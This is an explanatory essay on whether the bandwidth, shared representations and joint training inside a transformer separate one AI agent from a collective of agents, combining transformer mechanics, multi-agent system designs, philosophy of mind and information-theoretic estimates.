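# Communication Bandwidth, Shared Representations and Joint Training as a Line Between One AI Agent and a Collective

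## How the parts of one model and the members of an agent team are connected

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Nearly all current ones are transformers, which are stacks of many small components that pass long lists of numbers to one another through a single shared channel. One training process adjusts the settings of all the components together. Engineers also connect several running language models into an agent team, in which each member keeps its own record of the work and sends the others written messages. People tend to count the transformer as one thing and the team as several, possibly because the transformer's components communicate through a much wider channel than team members do, share an internal code, and were trained together. Whether these differences mark a real boundary between one agent and a collective, or only a difference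 of degree, depends on the details of both designs.

### One token through a transformer

A transformer works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens for two models that anyone can download. DeepSeek (2026) reports 128K for its V4 models. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next.

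Suppose the text so far ends in the token "Barack". The model first looks up that token's row in a table called the embedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The row is a vector, an ordered list of numbers, with 2,880 entries in the gpt-oss models, 4,096 in the smaller DeepSeek-V4 model and 7,168 in the larger. The lookup doesn't depend on the surrounding text, so "Barack" starts with the same vector in a biography and in a list of baby names.

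The vector then goes through a series of layers, 24 or 36 in gpt-oss and 43 or 61 in DeepSeek-V4. Each layer has an attention block, made up of several attention heads that run in parallel, followed by a feed-forward block, which many papers call an MLP. Each block takes the current vector as input, computes a vector of the same length and adds it to the input (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). The running total at each token position is called the residual stream.

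An attention head moves information from one position to another. For the token at position i, the head derives a query vector from the stream at i, and a key vector and a value vector from the stream at every position up to and including i. It multiplies the query with each key to get a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive shares that sum to one. The head then blends the values in those shares and adds the blend to the stream at i:

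output at position i = (a_i1 · v_1 + a_i2 · v_2 + … + a_ii · v_i) × W_O

Here a_ij is the share for position j, computed from q_i · k_j / √d, where d is the length of the query vector, and W_O is a matrix that turns the blend back into a vector as long as the stream. A model without heads can use only the current token to predict the next one. It can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", an example from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), but it can't learn anything that depends on earlier words. With heads, the vector at "Barack" can include information from earlier tokens showing that the text is a list of first names, which makes a comma more likely than "Obama" to come next.

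The feed-forward block works on each position separately. One matrix maps the vector to a longer list of values, a simple nonlinear function suppresses some of them, and another matrix maps the rest back to the width of the stream. Ferrando and colleagues report a common interpretation of this block as a memory, in which each value measures how well the input matches some pattern, and the stronger the match, the more of a stored vector the block adds. In gpt-oss-120b, these blocks hold 114.71 billion of the 116.83 billion parameters. OpenAI divides each block into 128 "experts", and a small router picks four of them for each token. An "expert" here is a set of weights inside a layer, and the term doesn't imply a separate task or point of view.

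After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector at "Barack" into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software uses these probabilities to draw one token, say "Obama", appends it to the text and runs the model again. Each run adds only one token to the text, however much information the final vector contained.

The residual stream matters most for the comparison with a team. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing and all layers communicate through it. According to *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), it is the only such channel across layers and positions in a standard transformer. What one layer adds stays there until another component cancels it, so layer 30 can read directly what layer 2 wrote. The stream is also wide enough to carry many exchanges at once. In gpt-oss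 it has 2,880 numbers and a head works with vectors of 64, so different heads can write to parts of the stream that do not overlap.

Elhage and colleagues also point out that the stream has no built-in axes. Rotating every vector in it, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. A direction in the stream therefore has a meaning only because the model's components write and read it in matching ways. Another model may use the same direction for something else, even if its vectors have the same number of dimensions.

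Some recent designs modify the plain running sum. DeepSeek V4 makes the stream four times as wide, but each layer still reads a vector of the ordinary width, which is a learned mixture of the stream's four parts. The developers of the Kimi models let each layer attend over the outputs of earlier layers because, as *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) explains, each layer's share of a plain sum shrinks as the total grows. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) notes that the model can then learn which earlier outputs to read, whereas a standard stream adds them all equally. These changes make the reading more selective, but every layer still contributes to a common store of vectors.

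The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take into account, 131,072 for gpt-oss and one million for DeepSeek-V4. The KV cache stores the keys and values that the heads have already computed for earlier tokens. Earlier positions never depend on later ones, so these keys and values do not change and the model can reuse them for each new token. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of systems whose agents exchange internal states, describes two phases. In prefill, the model processes a whole prompt at once and fills the cache. In decode, it produces one token at a time and adds an entry for each. Some newer models replace the growing cache in many of their layers with a state of fixed size. In either form, the cache belongs to one run on one text. Two runs of the same model on different texts have different caches, and neither run has access to the other's.

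### Weights and training

The entries of all these matrices are the model's weights. They stay the same while people use the model, and training is the process that sets them. The model gets passages from a large collection of text and assigns a probability to each token that actually comes next. The loss measures how badly it did:

loss = −(1/n) × Σ log p(actual next token)

A model that gives the right token a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 on that token, and one that gives it 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. The gradient is a list with one number for each weight, and each number is the rate at which the loss would change if only that weight moved a little. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over a lot of text, about 32 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V4. The loss can have several terms. DeepSeek adds one for predicting a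 token further ahead and a small one for spreading the work evenly over the experts, and minimizes the weighted sum.

Training the layers together by gradient descent explains why they write to and read from the residual stream in matching ways. The gradient for a weight in layer 2 depends on what all the later layers do with layer 2's output. If layer 30 makes good use of a pattern that layer 2 writes weakly, the gradient strengthens that pattern. Engineers don't need to specify a code for the two layers, because each layer changes according to its effect on the other. Joint training means this mutual adjustment toward a common objective, which is a stronger condition than training two things on the same data.

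### One message through an agent team

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a typical agent team, which the company built to answer research questions from the web. A lead agent plans how to answer the question and saves the plan to an external memory, because the software truncates any context longer than 200,000 tokens. It then writes a task description for each of several subagents. Each subagent starts with its own context window, runs searches, reads the results, searches again, and returns condensed findings. The lead agent combines these findings, orders more searches if needed, and passes the result to another agent that adds the citations.

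Much information is lost in such an exchange. While the lead agent writes a task description, its residual streams and KV cache hold a detailed record of the user's question and its own planning, but it sends only a sequence of tokens. Each token is a choice among one or two hundred thousand symbols, so it carries at most about 18 bits. The software copies this text into the subagent's context, and the subagent's model runs a prefill to build a new cache from only the text and its own instructions. Liu calls this round trip, in which the sender decodes into tokens and the receiver encodes them again, the "language bottleneck". Information is also lost in the other direction, since a subagent may read fifty web pages and send the lead agent only a few paragraphs about them. A relay message is a text that one agent passes to the next in place of its whole context.

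When a lead agent's instructions are too brief, subagents can misread the task or duplicate work. Anthropic's engineers at first let the lead agent give short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others did the same work on 2025 supply chains. The engineers then had the lead agent give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to the task. For long results such as code or reports, they recommend that a subagent save its work to a file and send the lead only a reference, so that details aren't lost through repeated retelling.

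The subagents in that system could not coordinate with one another, and the lead agent had to wait for a whole batch to finish. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the manual for an experimental feature of its programming tool, describes a more connected team, whose members write to each other directly. Each has a mailbox, an ordinary file on disk, and most teams also keep a shared task list from which members claim work. A new teammate receives an opening prompt and loads the same project instructions as the lead, but does not receive the lead's conversation history. The members can thus share files, tasks and text, but not a residual stream or a cache.

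| | Parts of one transformer | Members of an agent team |
| :- | :- | :- |
| **What they pass** | Vectors, which each component adds to a common stream | Text messages, and files that others can open |
| **How much** | Thousands of numbers per token position, at every layer | As many tokens as the sender writes, each one choice from the vocabulary |
| **In what code** | An internal one that holds only within that model | Natural language or program code, which people and other models can also read |
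| **How the parts were trained** | Gradient descent adjusted all of them at once on one loss | It varies: the members may be copies of one model or different models |

Developers optimize the members separately in only some agent teams, although the last row is often simplified to say this of all teams. In the research system of 2025, the lead agent and the subagents ran on different models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 respectively. In a Claude Code team, a teammate runs the lead's current model unless the user or a setting names another. By default, then, the team consists of several runs of a single set of weights, and its members were not optimized separately.

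Copies of a model are not necessarily jointly trained in the sense that two of its layers are. Joint training has to account for the effect of one part on another, and a developer can train a model on text and solitary tasks without ever including a case in which one copy's message helps or hinders another copy. Unlike unrelated models, copies share internal representations, so one copy could in principle use another's vectors, but the mailbox they communicate through doesn't carry them.

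### Two senses of "agent"

So far, this report has used "agent" in its engineering sense. Anthropic defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". A large language model (LLM) produces text, software carries out any search or command in that text and adds the result to the model's context, and the model runs again. The software developer Simon Willison calls this the "tools in a loop" variant of the term, and engineers also use other definitions. In philosophy, an agent is a system that pursues goals by acting on what it takes to be true. People are agents in this sense, and many philosophers would include at least some animals and perhaps some organizations.

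The engineering and philosophical senses of "agent" can give different counts. In the engineering sense, a lead with five subagents is six agents because six loops are running, each with its own context. In the philosophical sense, the number depends on what has goals and a view of the situation. That might be every loop, only the loops that are complex enough, or only the team as a whole. A single pass through a transformer's layers produces a probability for each token in the vocabulary but does nothing in the world, so the natural candidate for an agent is the model together with the loop that lets it act. The heads and feed-forward blocks are parts of that candidate.

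One argument is that the differences in the table explain why the heads and layers of a transformer belong to one agent in the philosophical sense, while the members of a team are several agents, even if they all work towards the same result. The reason given is that a wide channel, a common internal code and joint training integrate the parts of a model in a way that exchanging text cannot.

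## The argument that integration makes one agent

A transformer is easy to describe as a crowd, and some researchers have described the human mind the same way. In *The Society of Mind*, Marvin Minsky (1986) tried to explain how an intelligent mind could be made of "many little parts, each mindless by itself", which he called agents. His main example is a child building a tower of blocks, which no single agent could do alone. An agent called Builder makes towers only by calling on other agents, which choose a place, add a block and decide whether the tower is high enough. The agent that adds a block relies on others that find a block, get it and put it on top, and these rely on simpler agents that see, grasp, move and release.

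The parts have to be simple for the theory to explain anything. The philosopher John Haugeland points out in *Semantic Engines* that a theory hasn't explained thinking if it puts a little person, or homunculus, inside the head to direct the thoughts, because the homunculus has to think too. Homuncular views like Minsky's avoid this problem by splitting the work among simpler and simpler homunculi, until the jobs at the bottom take no thought.

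A transformer fits this description at least as well as a child does. An attention head does one small job, and the model's abilities come from many heads and feed-forward blocks working together. So why call the model one agent rather than a collective of heads?

One reply is that heads aren't agents. A collective consists of several agents, and a head has no goals and no view of its situation. This is true, but it doesn't explain why the members of an agent team, which are much better candidates for having goals, don't together make up one agent. The reply also depends on the parts being simple, so it couldn't settle whether a large model was still one agent if some component turned out to plan and pursue a goal of its own. Minsky listed what gives his agents "unity or personality" among the questions a theory of mind should answer, and pointing out that the parts are simple doesn't answer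 it.

### The argument in three premises

In practice, people count one model as one agent and a team as many without worrying about what justifies the count. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, observe that AI companies build single models, benchmarks rank single models, and forecasters wait for a single superintelligence. They prefer diverse teams of AI agents, but they count the same way. The following argument would justify this way of counting.

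1. The parts of one model share a wide channel, an internal code and their training.
2. The agents in a team have only a narrow channel, and developers optimize them separately.
3. Anything whose parts have the integration described in premise 1 is one agent, and nothing else is.

So one model is one agent, and a team is a collective.

Premises 1 and 2 are empirical claims about machines that engineers can check. Premise 3 is a philosophical claim that links how the machines work to how many agents there are. Its first part, that integration is *enough* for being one agent, implies that the model is one agent. Its second part, that integration is *necessary*, implies that the team is not. Someone could accept the first part and still hold that a team can become one agent in another way, as some philosophers believe companies and courts do through their procedures for reaching decisions.

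Taken literally, premise 3 is too strong, because a network that labels photographs also has a wide channel, an internal code and joint training, but it doesn't pursue any goals. The premise is more plausible as a rule for counting agents in a system that does pursue goals. The system's parts belong to one agent if they have this integration, and otherwise there are several agents or none. The conclusion about teams also has to be that they are *merely* collectives, since a collective could in principle also form one larger agent.

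Premise 3 also combines three properties that can occur separately. Copies of one model working as a team share an internal code but have no channel that carries it. Two models could train together on a joint task and still communicate only in text. If a system needs all three properties to be one agent, one that lacks any of them is several agents. That seems a lot to require, and which of the three matters may depend on the case.

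### What would make the line principled

A line between one agent and several can be useful without being principled. Lawyers and accountants often draw such lines and choose them partly for convenience. To be principled, the line in premise 3 should do three things.

A line between one agent and a collective should classify clear cases correctly. A person is one agent, and two strangers who write to each other are two. We should reject a line that counts the strangers as one agent or a healthy person as several.

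A criterion for counting agents should explain why the property it uses matters to agency. Suppose that every familiar AI agent ran on hardware with its own serial number. Counting serial numbers would then give the right number of agents, but serial numbers have nothing to do with pursuing goals, so we would have no reason to trust the count in an unfamiliar case.

A bandwidth criterion should also have a threshold that isn't arbitrary. Bandwidth comes in degrees, so there has to be a reason why a system with slightly less of it is several agents and a system with slightly more is one. The reason might be that few systems fall in the middle, or that systems behave differently once their bandwidth passes a certain point.

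### Where interaction drops off

The most useful account of thresholds is in Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). Simon wanted a way of dividing complex systems into parts that would work for firms as well as for molecules. He proposed finding the boundaries in social systems by who interacts with whom rather than who lives close to whom, so that a boundary is a place where interaction drops off.

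His example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms insulate well, but the partitions that divide each room into cubicles insulate badly. The table below covers two rooms, A and B, with two cubicles each. Each number is an illustrative rate, in degrees per hour, at which one cubicle's temperature moves towards another's for every degree of difference between them.

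| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| A1 | – | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| A2 | 1 | – | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| B1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | – | 1 |
| B2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | – |

With these rates, the temperature difference between cubicles in the same room shrinks in proportion to e^(−2.02t), where t is the time in hours, and the difference between the rooms' average temperatures shrinks in proportion to e^(−0.04t). Suppose A1 starts at 30 degrees, A2 at 20, B1 at 16 and B2 at 10. After two hours, the cubicles within each room are less than 0.2 degrees apart, but the rooms' averages still differ by about 11 degrees. The averages take about a hundred hours to get within 0.2 degrees of each other.

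Simon calls such a system nearly decomposable. One can arrange its matrix so that the large entries form square blocks along the diagonal and every entry outside the blocks is below some small number ε. He concludes that each block behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only "in an aggregate way" in the long run, so one thermometer per room is enough to track temperatures across the building.

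This is a fair picture of an agent team. A subagent works for a while on its own context, nearly independently of the rest, then gives the lead agent a few paragraphs of findings, the equivalent of a single thermometer reading. This independence also has practical value. Singer and Garzino Demo cite work on scientific communities in which closely connected, like-minded groups settle too early on whatever the first results suggest. For decades most researchers blamed stomach acid for peptic ulcers, and the correct explanation, a bacterial infection, survived because a few dissenters kept working on it. If the members of a team share everything at every step, they may lose the separate judgment that is one reason for having a team.

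Simon's account also shows how a threshold can avoid being arbitrary. In the table, any ε between 0.01 and 1 picks out the same two rooms, so the exact choice hardly matters. In chemistry, covalent bonds typically take 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole to break and hydrogen bonds about 10, so a cutoff just below the covalent bonds divides matter into molecules. But ionic bonds generally fall in between, and whether two atoms joined by one belong to the same unit depends on where we put the cutoff. Simon accepts this, writing that how many systems count as nearly decomposable depends on "how good an approximation we insist upon".

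He also offers an explanation for why nature has so many gaps of this kind. Two watchmakers build watches of 1,000 parts, and phone calls keep interrupting them. One builds stable subassemblies of ten parts and loses only a little work at each call. The other has to start the watch over. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part, the second watchmaker needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. Complex things built from stable, weakly connected units are therefore more likely to have had time to form. It is less clear whether AI systems will show the same gaps, since engineers can connect two models as tightly or as loosely as they like and may have reasons to try everything in between.

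The larger problem for premise 3 is that Simon's method gives boundaries at many levels. Employees interact more within their department than outside it, and departments interact more within their firm. A lead agent and its subagents also interact more with one another than with other teams. Both the team and each of its members are therefore units by this measure, and the drop in interaction doesn't show which one is the agent.

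### Wide channels and narrow interfaces

Haugeland applied Simon's ideas to the mind. His essay *Mind Embodied and Embedded* is about whether mind, body and world are really separate. In a definition that Kenneth Aizawa quotes in *Haugeland on Systems*, a component is a fairly self-contained part of a system that interacts with the other components only through interfaces. An interface is a point of contact where the interactions are "well-defined, reliable, and relatively simple".

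Adams and Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, illustrate this with a university. The members of a philosophy department may have offices all over campus, but the department is still one component because they work together intensively, for example when they meet to decide whom to hire. The dean only gets a report of the decision. In an agent team, the findings that a subagent sends to the lead are like that report. The communication between the layers of a model is more like the meeting.

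Haugeland argues that two things are no longer separate components when the traffic between them is intense and has no simple structure. If an ant's path depends at every moment on the details of the beach, we have to treat the ant and the beach as a unit to understand the path. He thinks the same of the brain and the fingers. On the usual picture, a rational mind sends orders to a physical body. In the version of the essay in *Having Thought* (1998), Haugeland argues that the nerves between the brain and the fingers carry too much, with too little structure, for that picture to be right, and that mind and body form "a single closely-knit unity".

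This gives premise 3 its best answer to why integration matters to agency. We attribute goals and beliefs to something partly to explain what it does. If two parts meet at a narrow interface, we can explain what one of them does from its own state and the few messages it received. For example, one of Anthropic's subagents investigated the 2021 chip crisis in the car industry, and its short instructions are enough to explain why. If the parts interact intensively at every step, we can't explain a single part this way, and the whole is the smallest thing whose behavior makes sense in terms of goals.

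But if the argument depends on bandwidth alone, it proves too much. Haugeland says he gets from Berkeley to San Jose by taking Interstate 880 south and staying on it until the end, and he concludes that the road is integral to his ability to find the way. Adams and Maher defend him against several critics but add a case of their own. When Nat goes bungee jumping, nobody can explain how his body moves without mentioning the cord, yet none of his thinking takes place in the cord. They suggest that a system has a mind only if it engages in meaningful activity for which the system as a whole takes responsibility.

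Premise 3 as a whole can handle the cord and the road, since neither shares an internal code or joint training with the person. But then the right verdict depends on the code and the training, and very little on the bandwidth.

Andy Clark (2007), in *Re-Inventing Ourselves*, agrees that interactions determine where the interfaces are but denies that an interface has to be narrow. Computers on a very fast network can exchange huge amounts of data and sometimes work as a single resource. We still count them as separate machines because we can easily unplug one and put another in its place. By this test, a subagent is a separate component because the lead can send the same task description to a fresh copy or to a different model. A layer isn't separate in this way, because a layer from another model would generally read and write the wrong directions in the residual stream. Training fitted the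 layers to each other, which makes them inseparable. Clark's test therefore supports the verdicts in the conclusion, but for a different reason.

Clark also describes an experiment in which a monkey with electrodes in its brain learned to move a cursor by neural activity alone. When the researchers inserted a robot arm into the loop, which added delays of 60 to 90 milliseconds, the monkey's performance dropped sharply and took two days of practice to recover. The researchers found lasting changes in the neurons and proposed that the brain had assimilated the arm's dynamics. Clark takes such cases as evidence that new equipment can become part of an agent. If he is right, mutual adjustment matters more than the number of bits per second, though in this case only the monkey's brain adjusted.

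The claim that integration is necessary also has counterexamples. Aizawa objects to Haugeland that anatomists speak of the muscular system, although the muscles of the eye and the calf have no natural interface with each other. A common function and mechanism seem to unite them. In the discussion below Aizawa's post, Marcin Miłkowski replies that two mobile phones also share a function but don't form a system. That seems right, so a common purpose can't be enough to make a system, let alone an agent. But given the example of the muscles, it remains possible that a common purpose, together with something else, could unite parts that hardly communicate.

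Haugeland adds the qualification that which interactions matter depends on "what we're trying to understand". The subagent alone may be the right unit for explaining one odd web search, and the whole team the right unit for explaining the final report. If the same is true of agents, then the number of agents depends in part on what we are trying to explain, and it is a mistake to look for a single line between one agent and many.

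### Integration by degrees

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) applies the idea of integration to AI. According to the EA Forum's entry *Collective superintelligence*, Bostrom defines this form of superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide for a reading group on the book, explains that such a system does best on tasks that divide into parallel parts, and that adding intellects or organizing them better can improve it. The guide also gives an example of how loosely existing collectives are integrated. If somebody steals chewing gum from a Target store, an employee can try to stop the thief as quickly as a person protecting their own gum would, but the organization does no new thinking about the problem. It did its thinking when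 it set up its procedures, perhaps over months or years.

In chapter 3, Bostrom says that a collective may eventually become one unified intellect if its integration keeps rising. Elsewhere, in a passage quoted on organism.earth, he asks whether the internet could become more than the backbone of "a loosely integrated collective superintelligence", something like a skull around a single emerging mind.

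The remark supports premise 3 by implying that integration determines whether there is one mind or many. It does little to establish the threshold, because "eventually" doesn't specify how much integration is enough, or whether there is a definite number of minds along the way. Philosophers explore this difficulty by imagining two minds that merge gradually. One intellect also may not be one agent, since a system could pool its knowledge very well and still contain parts with different goals.

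### The evidence for each premise

Premise 1 depends on how much information the parts of a transformer pass to one another. The residual stream is wide, but its width only sets an upper limit on that exchange, and heads that use a small fraction of it would be less integrated than they look in a diagram of the architecture. Researchers can measure this by tracing which components use the outputs of others, and by removing components to see how much the rest depended on them.

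Two kinds of experiment bear on premise 2. Some compare one agent that has the full context with a team that passes on summaries, to measure how much a narrow channel hurts performance. Others let team members exchange internal vectors, to test whether the channel has to be narrow. The claim about separate optimization already fails for teams of copies of the same model, and developers can also train the members of a team together.

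Premise 3 can be tested on whether wide channels are necessary and whether integration is enough. Organizations that hold a consistent position over time, although their members only talk and write to one another, are evidence against the claim that wide channels are necessary, as are teams that act as one with very little communication. If a brain with its wide connections intact could house more than one agent, integration wouldn't be enough. AI systems with intermediate integration are the best test of the threshold, because they show whether the ability to act as one improves abruptly at some point or gradually.

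## How much information passes between the parts of a transformer

The parts of a transformer pass less information to one another than their vectors could hold. Arguments that the channel between them is wide usually start from the number of bits one vector could hold, which is thousands of times larger than the number for a token. Estimating how much this overstates the information passed requires a few ideas from information theory.

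### Bits, mutual information and capacity

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Three such answers are enough to pick out one of eight equally likely options, and log2 N answers pick out one of N. When some options are likelier than others, the average information in finding out which one occurred is the entropy:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) · log2 p(x)

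A coin that lands on heads 99% of the time has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, because anyone could have guessed the result.

Mutual information measures how much a received signal Y reveals about a sent signal X. It is the uncertainty about X before Y arrives, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Suppose someone sends the results of fair coin tosses as zeros and ones over a line that flips 11% of the digits at random. Each toss has an entropy of one bit. A receiver who gets a 1 can be only 89% sure that the sender sent a 1, which leaves half a bit of uncertainty, so each digit carries only half a bit. The capacity of a channel is the most mutual information that any choice of inputs can achieve:

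C = max I(X; Y), over all ways of assigning probabilities to the inputs

For this line the capacity is half a bit per digit, however clever the sender is. A careless sender may achieve much less.

A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry at most log2 50,000 = 15.6 bits. Liu uses this limit to bound what a token can reveal about the vector that produced it:

I(vector; token) ≤ H(token) ≤ log2(vocabulary size)

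A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each has 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits, about 4,200 times as many as the token. Liu makes the same comparison with a figure of over 40,000 bits per vector, and points out that the vector also reflects the other candidate tokens and their probabilities, which are lost once the software draws one token. The ratio applies only to a single step, because a message of about 4,200 tokens could carry as many bits as the vector.

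These 65,536 bits are the vector's raw bandwidth, the number of bits its format can hold. Effective bandwidth is the number of bits that change what the receiver does.

### Why the raw figure is too high

A 16-bit number carries a full 16 bits of information only if it takes all its possible values equally often and the receiver can tell neighboring values apart. Neither condition is realistic. The values in a trained network cluster in a limited range, so many of the possible bit patterns hardly ever occur. Rounding also removes detail when a component adds a small number to a large running total. In the standard 16-bit format, the next value after 1,024 is 1,025, so adding 0.3 to 1,024 leaves it unchanged.

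Noise reduces the figure much further. If a number carries a signal of average power S (its average square) on top of random noise of average power N, and both follow a bell curve, the capacity is

C = ½ · log2(1 + S/N) bits per number

A signal with three times the power of the noise can carry one bit per number, or 4,096 bits for the whole vector. To carry all 16 bits per number, the signal would need about 4.3 billion times the power of the noise. A transformer's arithmetic is almost deterministic, so it has little noise in the ordinary sense. But everything that other components have added to the same stream acts like noise for a component that can't separate it from the message.

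The receiving part also limits how much information passes. An attention head that works with vectors of 64 numbers takes in only 64 combinations of the stream's 4,096 numbers. A neuron, which is one value in the longer list that a feed-forward block computes, takes in only one combination. The table compares the raw bandwidth of several links for a stream of this size, at 16 bits per number and 15.6 bits per token.

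| Link | Numbers passed per token position | Raw bits | Equivalent in tokens |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| **One token in a message** | – | 15.6 | 1 |
| **One neuron to another** | 1 | 16 | 1 |
| **One attention head to another** | 64 | 1,024 | 66 |
| **The whole stream, from one layer to the next** | 4,096 | 65,536 | 4,200 |

A neuron can pass another neuron about as much information per step as one agent passes another with a single token, even before allowing for noise.

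### How much text one vector can hold

One way to estimate effective bandwidth is to measure how much text a model can recover from a single vector. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) froze the weights of several language models, put one extra vector in front of a text, and adjusted that vector by gradient descent until the model predicted the text from it. They did this for 50 texts of each length and looked for the greatest length at which the model predicted more than 99% of the tokens correctly, given the correct earlier tokens.

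Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce book passages of 1,568 tokens from a single vector of 4,096 entries. It may have seen the books in training, but it did just as well on fan fiction that appeared online after October 2024. It could reproduce only 792 tokens of random dictionary words.

These lengths overstate how much information the vector holds, because the model can guess a lot of English without help. Kuratov and colleagues therefore also measured how much the vector reduced the model's uncertainty about the text, which approximates the mutual information between the two. The reduction was about 4,870 bits for books, 4,770 for fan fiction and 4,540 for random words. It was nearly the same for all three, as expected if the vector has a fixed capacity. The model could reproduce a text completely if its total uncertainty about the text was below this capacity. For texts above it, the vector reduced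 the uncertainty by about the same amount each time.

The 4,870 bits are roughly 7% of the raw 65,536, or 1.2 bits per number. For Llama-3.2-1B, the figure was about 2,120 bits out of 32,768. The results also show that 15.6 bits per token is usually too high an estimate. If 1,568 tokens of a book fit into 4,870 bits, each token averaged only about three bits that the model couldn't have predicted.

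Effective bandwidth also depends on the receiver. Among models with around a billion parameters, the longest text a model could reproduce from one vector ranged from 128 to 512 tokens. Newer models generally did better than older ones, even where their vectors had the same raw capacity. The maximum length grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors, and Llama-3.2-1B could reproduce 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors.

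The figure of 4,870 bits comes from searching for the best vector separately for each text, with full access to the receiving model's gradients. No layer can do that while the model is running, so the figure doesn't show how much one layer normally passes to the next. Kuratov and colleagues report that compressors that must turn any text into vectors in a single pass rarely fit more than about ten tokens into each vector without loss. The receiving model also had up to 1,568 steps to read the vector, so it used only a few bits at a time. However, the frozen models had never learned to decode such vectors, and parts that train together might do better. A few thousand bits per vector seems a reasonable guess for the channel's capacity, but the actual traffic may be far lower.

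### How the parts share the stream

Components read from the residual stream and write to it by multiplying with matrices, apart from a rescaling step before each read. Suppose an early layer has computed a result z, multiplies it by an output matrix W_out and adds the product to the stream x. A later layer reads the stream by multiplying it with an input matrix W_in:

W_in · (x + W_out · z) = W_in · x + (W_in · W_out) · z

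The product W_in · W_out acts as a direct connection between the two layers, however many others lie between them. Elhage and colleagues call its entries virtual weights, because they aren't stored in the model's files and have to be computed by multiplying the two matrices. In a stream with only two numbers, if the early layer writes along the direction (1, 0) and the later one reads along (0.6, 0.8), the virtual weight is 0.6, and the later layer receives 60% of what the early one wrote. If the later layer reads along (0, 1) instead, the virtual weight is zero, and the two layers have no direct link even though they share a stream.

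Heads can easily stay separate in this way, since each is usually between a tenth and a hundredth as wide as the stream, according to Elhage and colleagues.

The stream as a whole is crowded, however. A feed-forward block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway up a 50-layer model, the layers below have 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and so do the layers above. Elhage and colleagues expect competition for space in the stream. They've seen hints that some neurons and heads clear space for later layers by reading a value from the stream and writing back its negative.

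A model can also place more signals in the stream than the stream has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. Only 768 directions in a 768-dimensional space can be perpendicular to each other, but vastly more can be nearly perpendicular. Wang (2026) calculates in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* that two random directions in this space typically overlap by about 0.036. A component that reads one direction therefore picks up about 3.6% of any signal along another.

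This small overlap adds up. If k other components write with equal strength along random directions, the interference is typically √(k/768) times the size of the signal, or 0.11 for ten components and 0.36 for a hundred. By the formula for noisy channels, a link could carry about 1.6 bits per step with a hundred others active, and half a bit with 768. Superposition lets a model have far more links than dimensions, provided that few of them are active at once, but it doesn't increase the total information the stream can hold.

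### Measuring the link between two heads

The virtual weights between two heads form a large matrix, and researchers usually reduce it to a single number. The composition score of Elhage and colleagues is

score = ‖R · W‖ / (‖R‖ · ‖W‖)

Here W is the matrix that turns what the earlier head reads into what it writes, R is the matrix through which the later head reads, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is 0 when the later head reads nothing the earlier one writes, and 1 when the earlier head writes in only one direction and the later head reads only that direction.

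A head reads its input through a query, a key and a value, so each pair of heads has three scores. Two heads compose through the query or the key if the earlier one influences where the later one attends, and through the value if it influences what the later one copies. Elhage and colleagues say that two heads linked through the value act more like a single unit with its own attention pattern.

The best-known example of composition is the induction head, which lets a model continue a sequence it has seen before. Suppose a text contains "Barack Obama" and later "Barack" again. An earlier head adds information about the previous token to each position, so the position of "Obama" also contains information about "Barack". At the second "Barack", the induction head's query matches that information in the key at "Obama", and the head copies "Obama". For this to work, the earlier head has to write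 the information along a direction that the induction head reads.

This was the only substantial composition Elhage and colleagues found in the small two-layer model they analyzed. It ran from one head in the first layer to the keys of a few heads in the second, and most heads had no substantial link with any other. They later reported a software error in the diagram of these scores, so its details need some caution.

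### Links that use one or two directions

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, looked for such links in two small models, GPT-2 small and Pythia-160m. They started with pairs of heads that earlier experiments had shown to interact. These pairs often had composition scores no higher than those of random pairs, so the scores were not a reliable way to identify interacting heads.

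They then split each head's matrix into 64 components, each reading along one direction and writing along one direction, which made the links much clearer. One component of a head in layer 8 had a score with a particular later head that was about five standard deviations above the average of the others. The link between another pair of heads used two components. With this method, they found no such narrow link between the heads that make up the induction mechanism.

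The head in layer 8 helps GPT-2 with sentences in which John and Mary go to a store and John gives a drink to someone. The likely continuation is "Mary", and a group of heads reduces the attention that a later head pays to "John". Merullo and colleagues replaced the output of one of these heads with a point on the line along which its component writes. Moving the point along the line switched the later head from one name to the other. The point's position determined whether the later head should avoid the first or second name, whatever the names were, and that choice is one bit of information.

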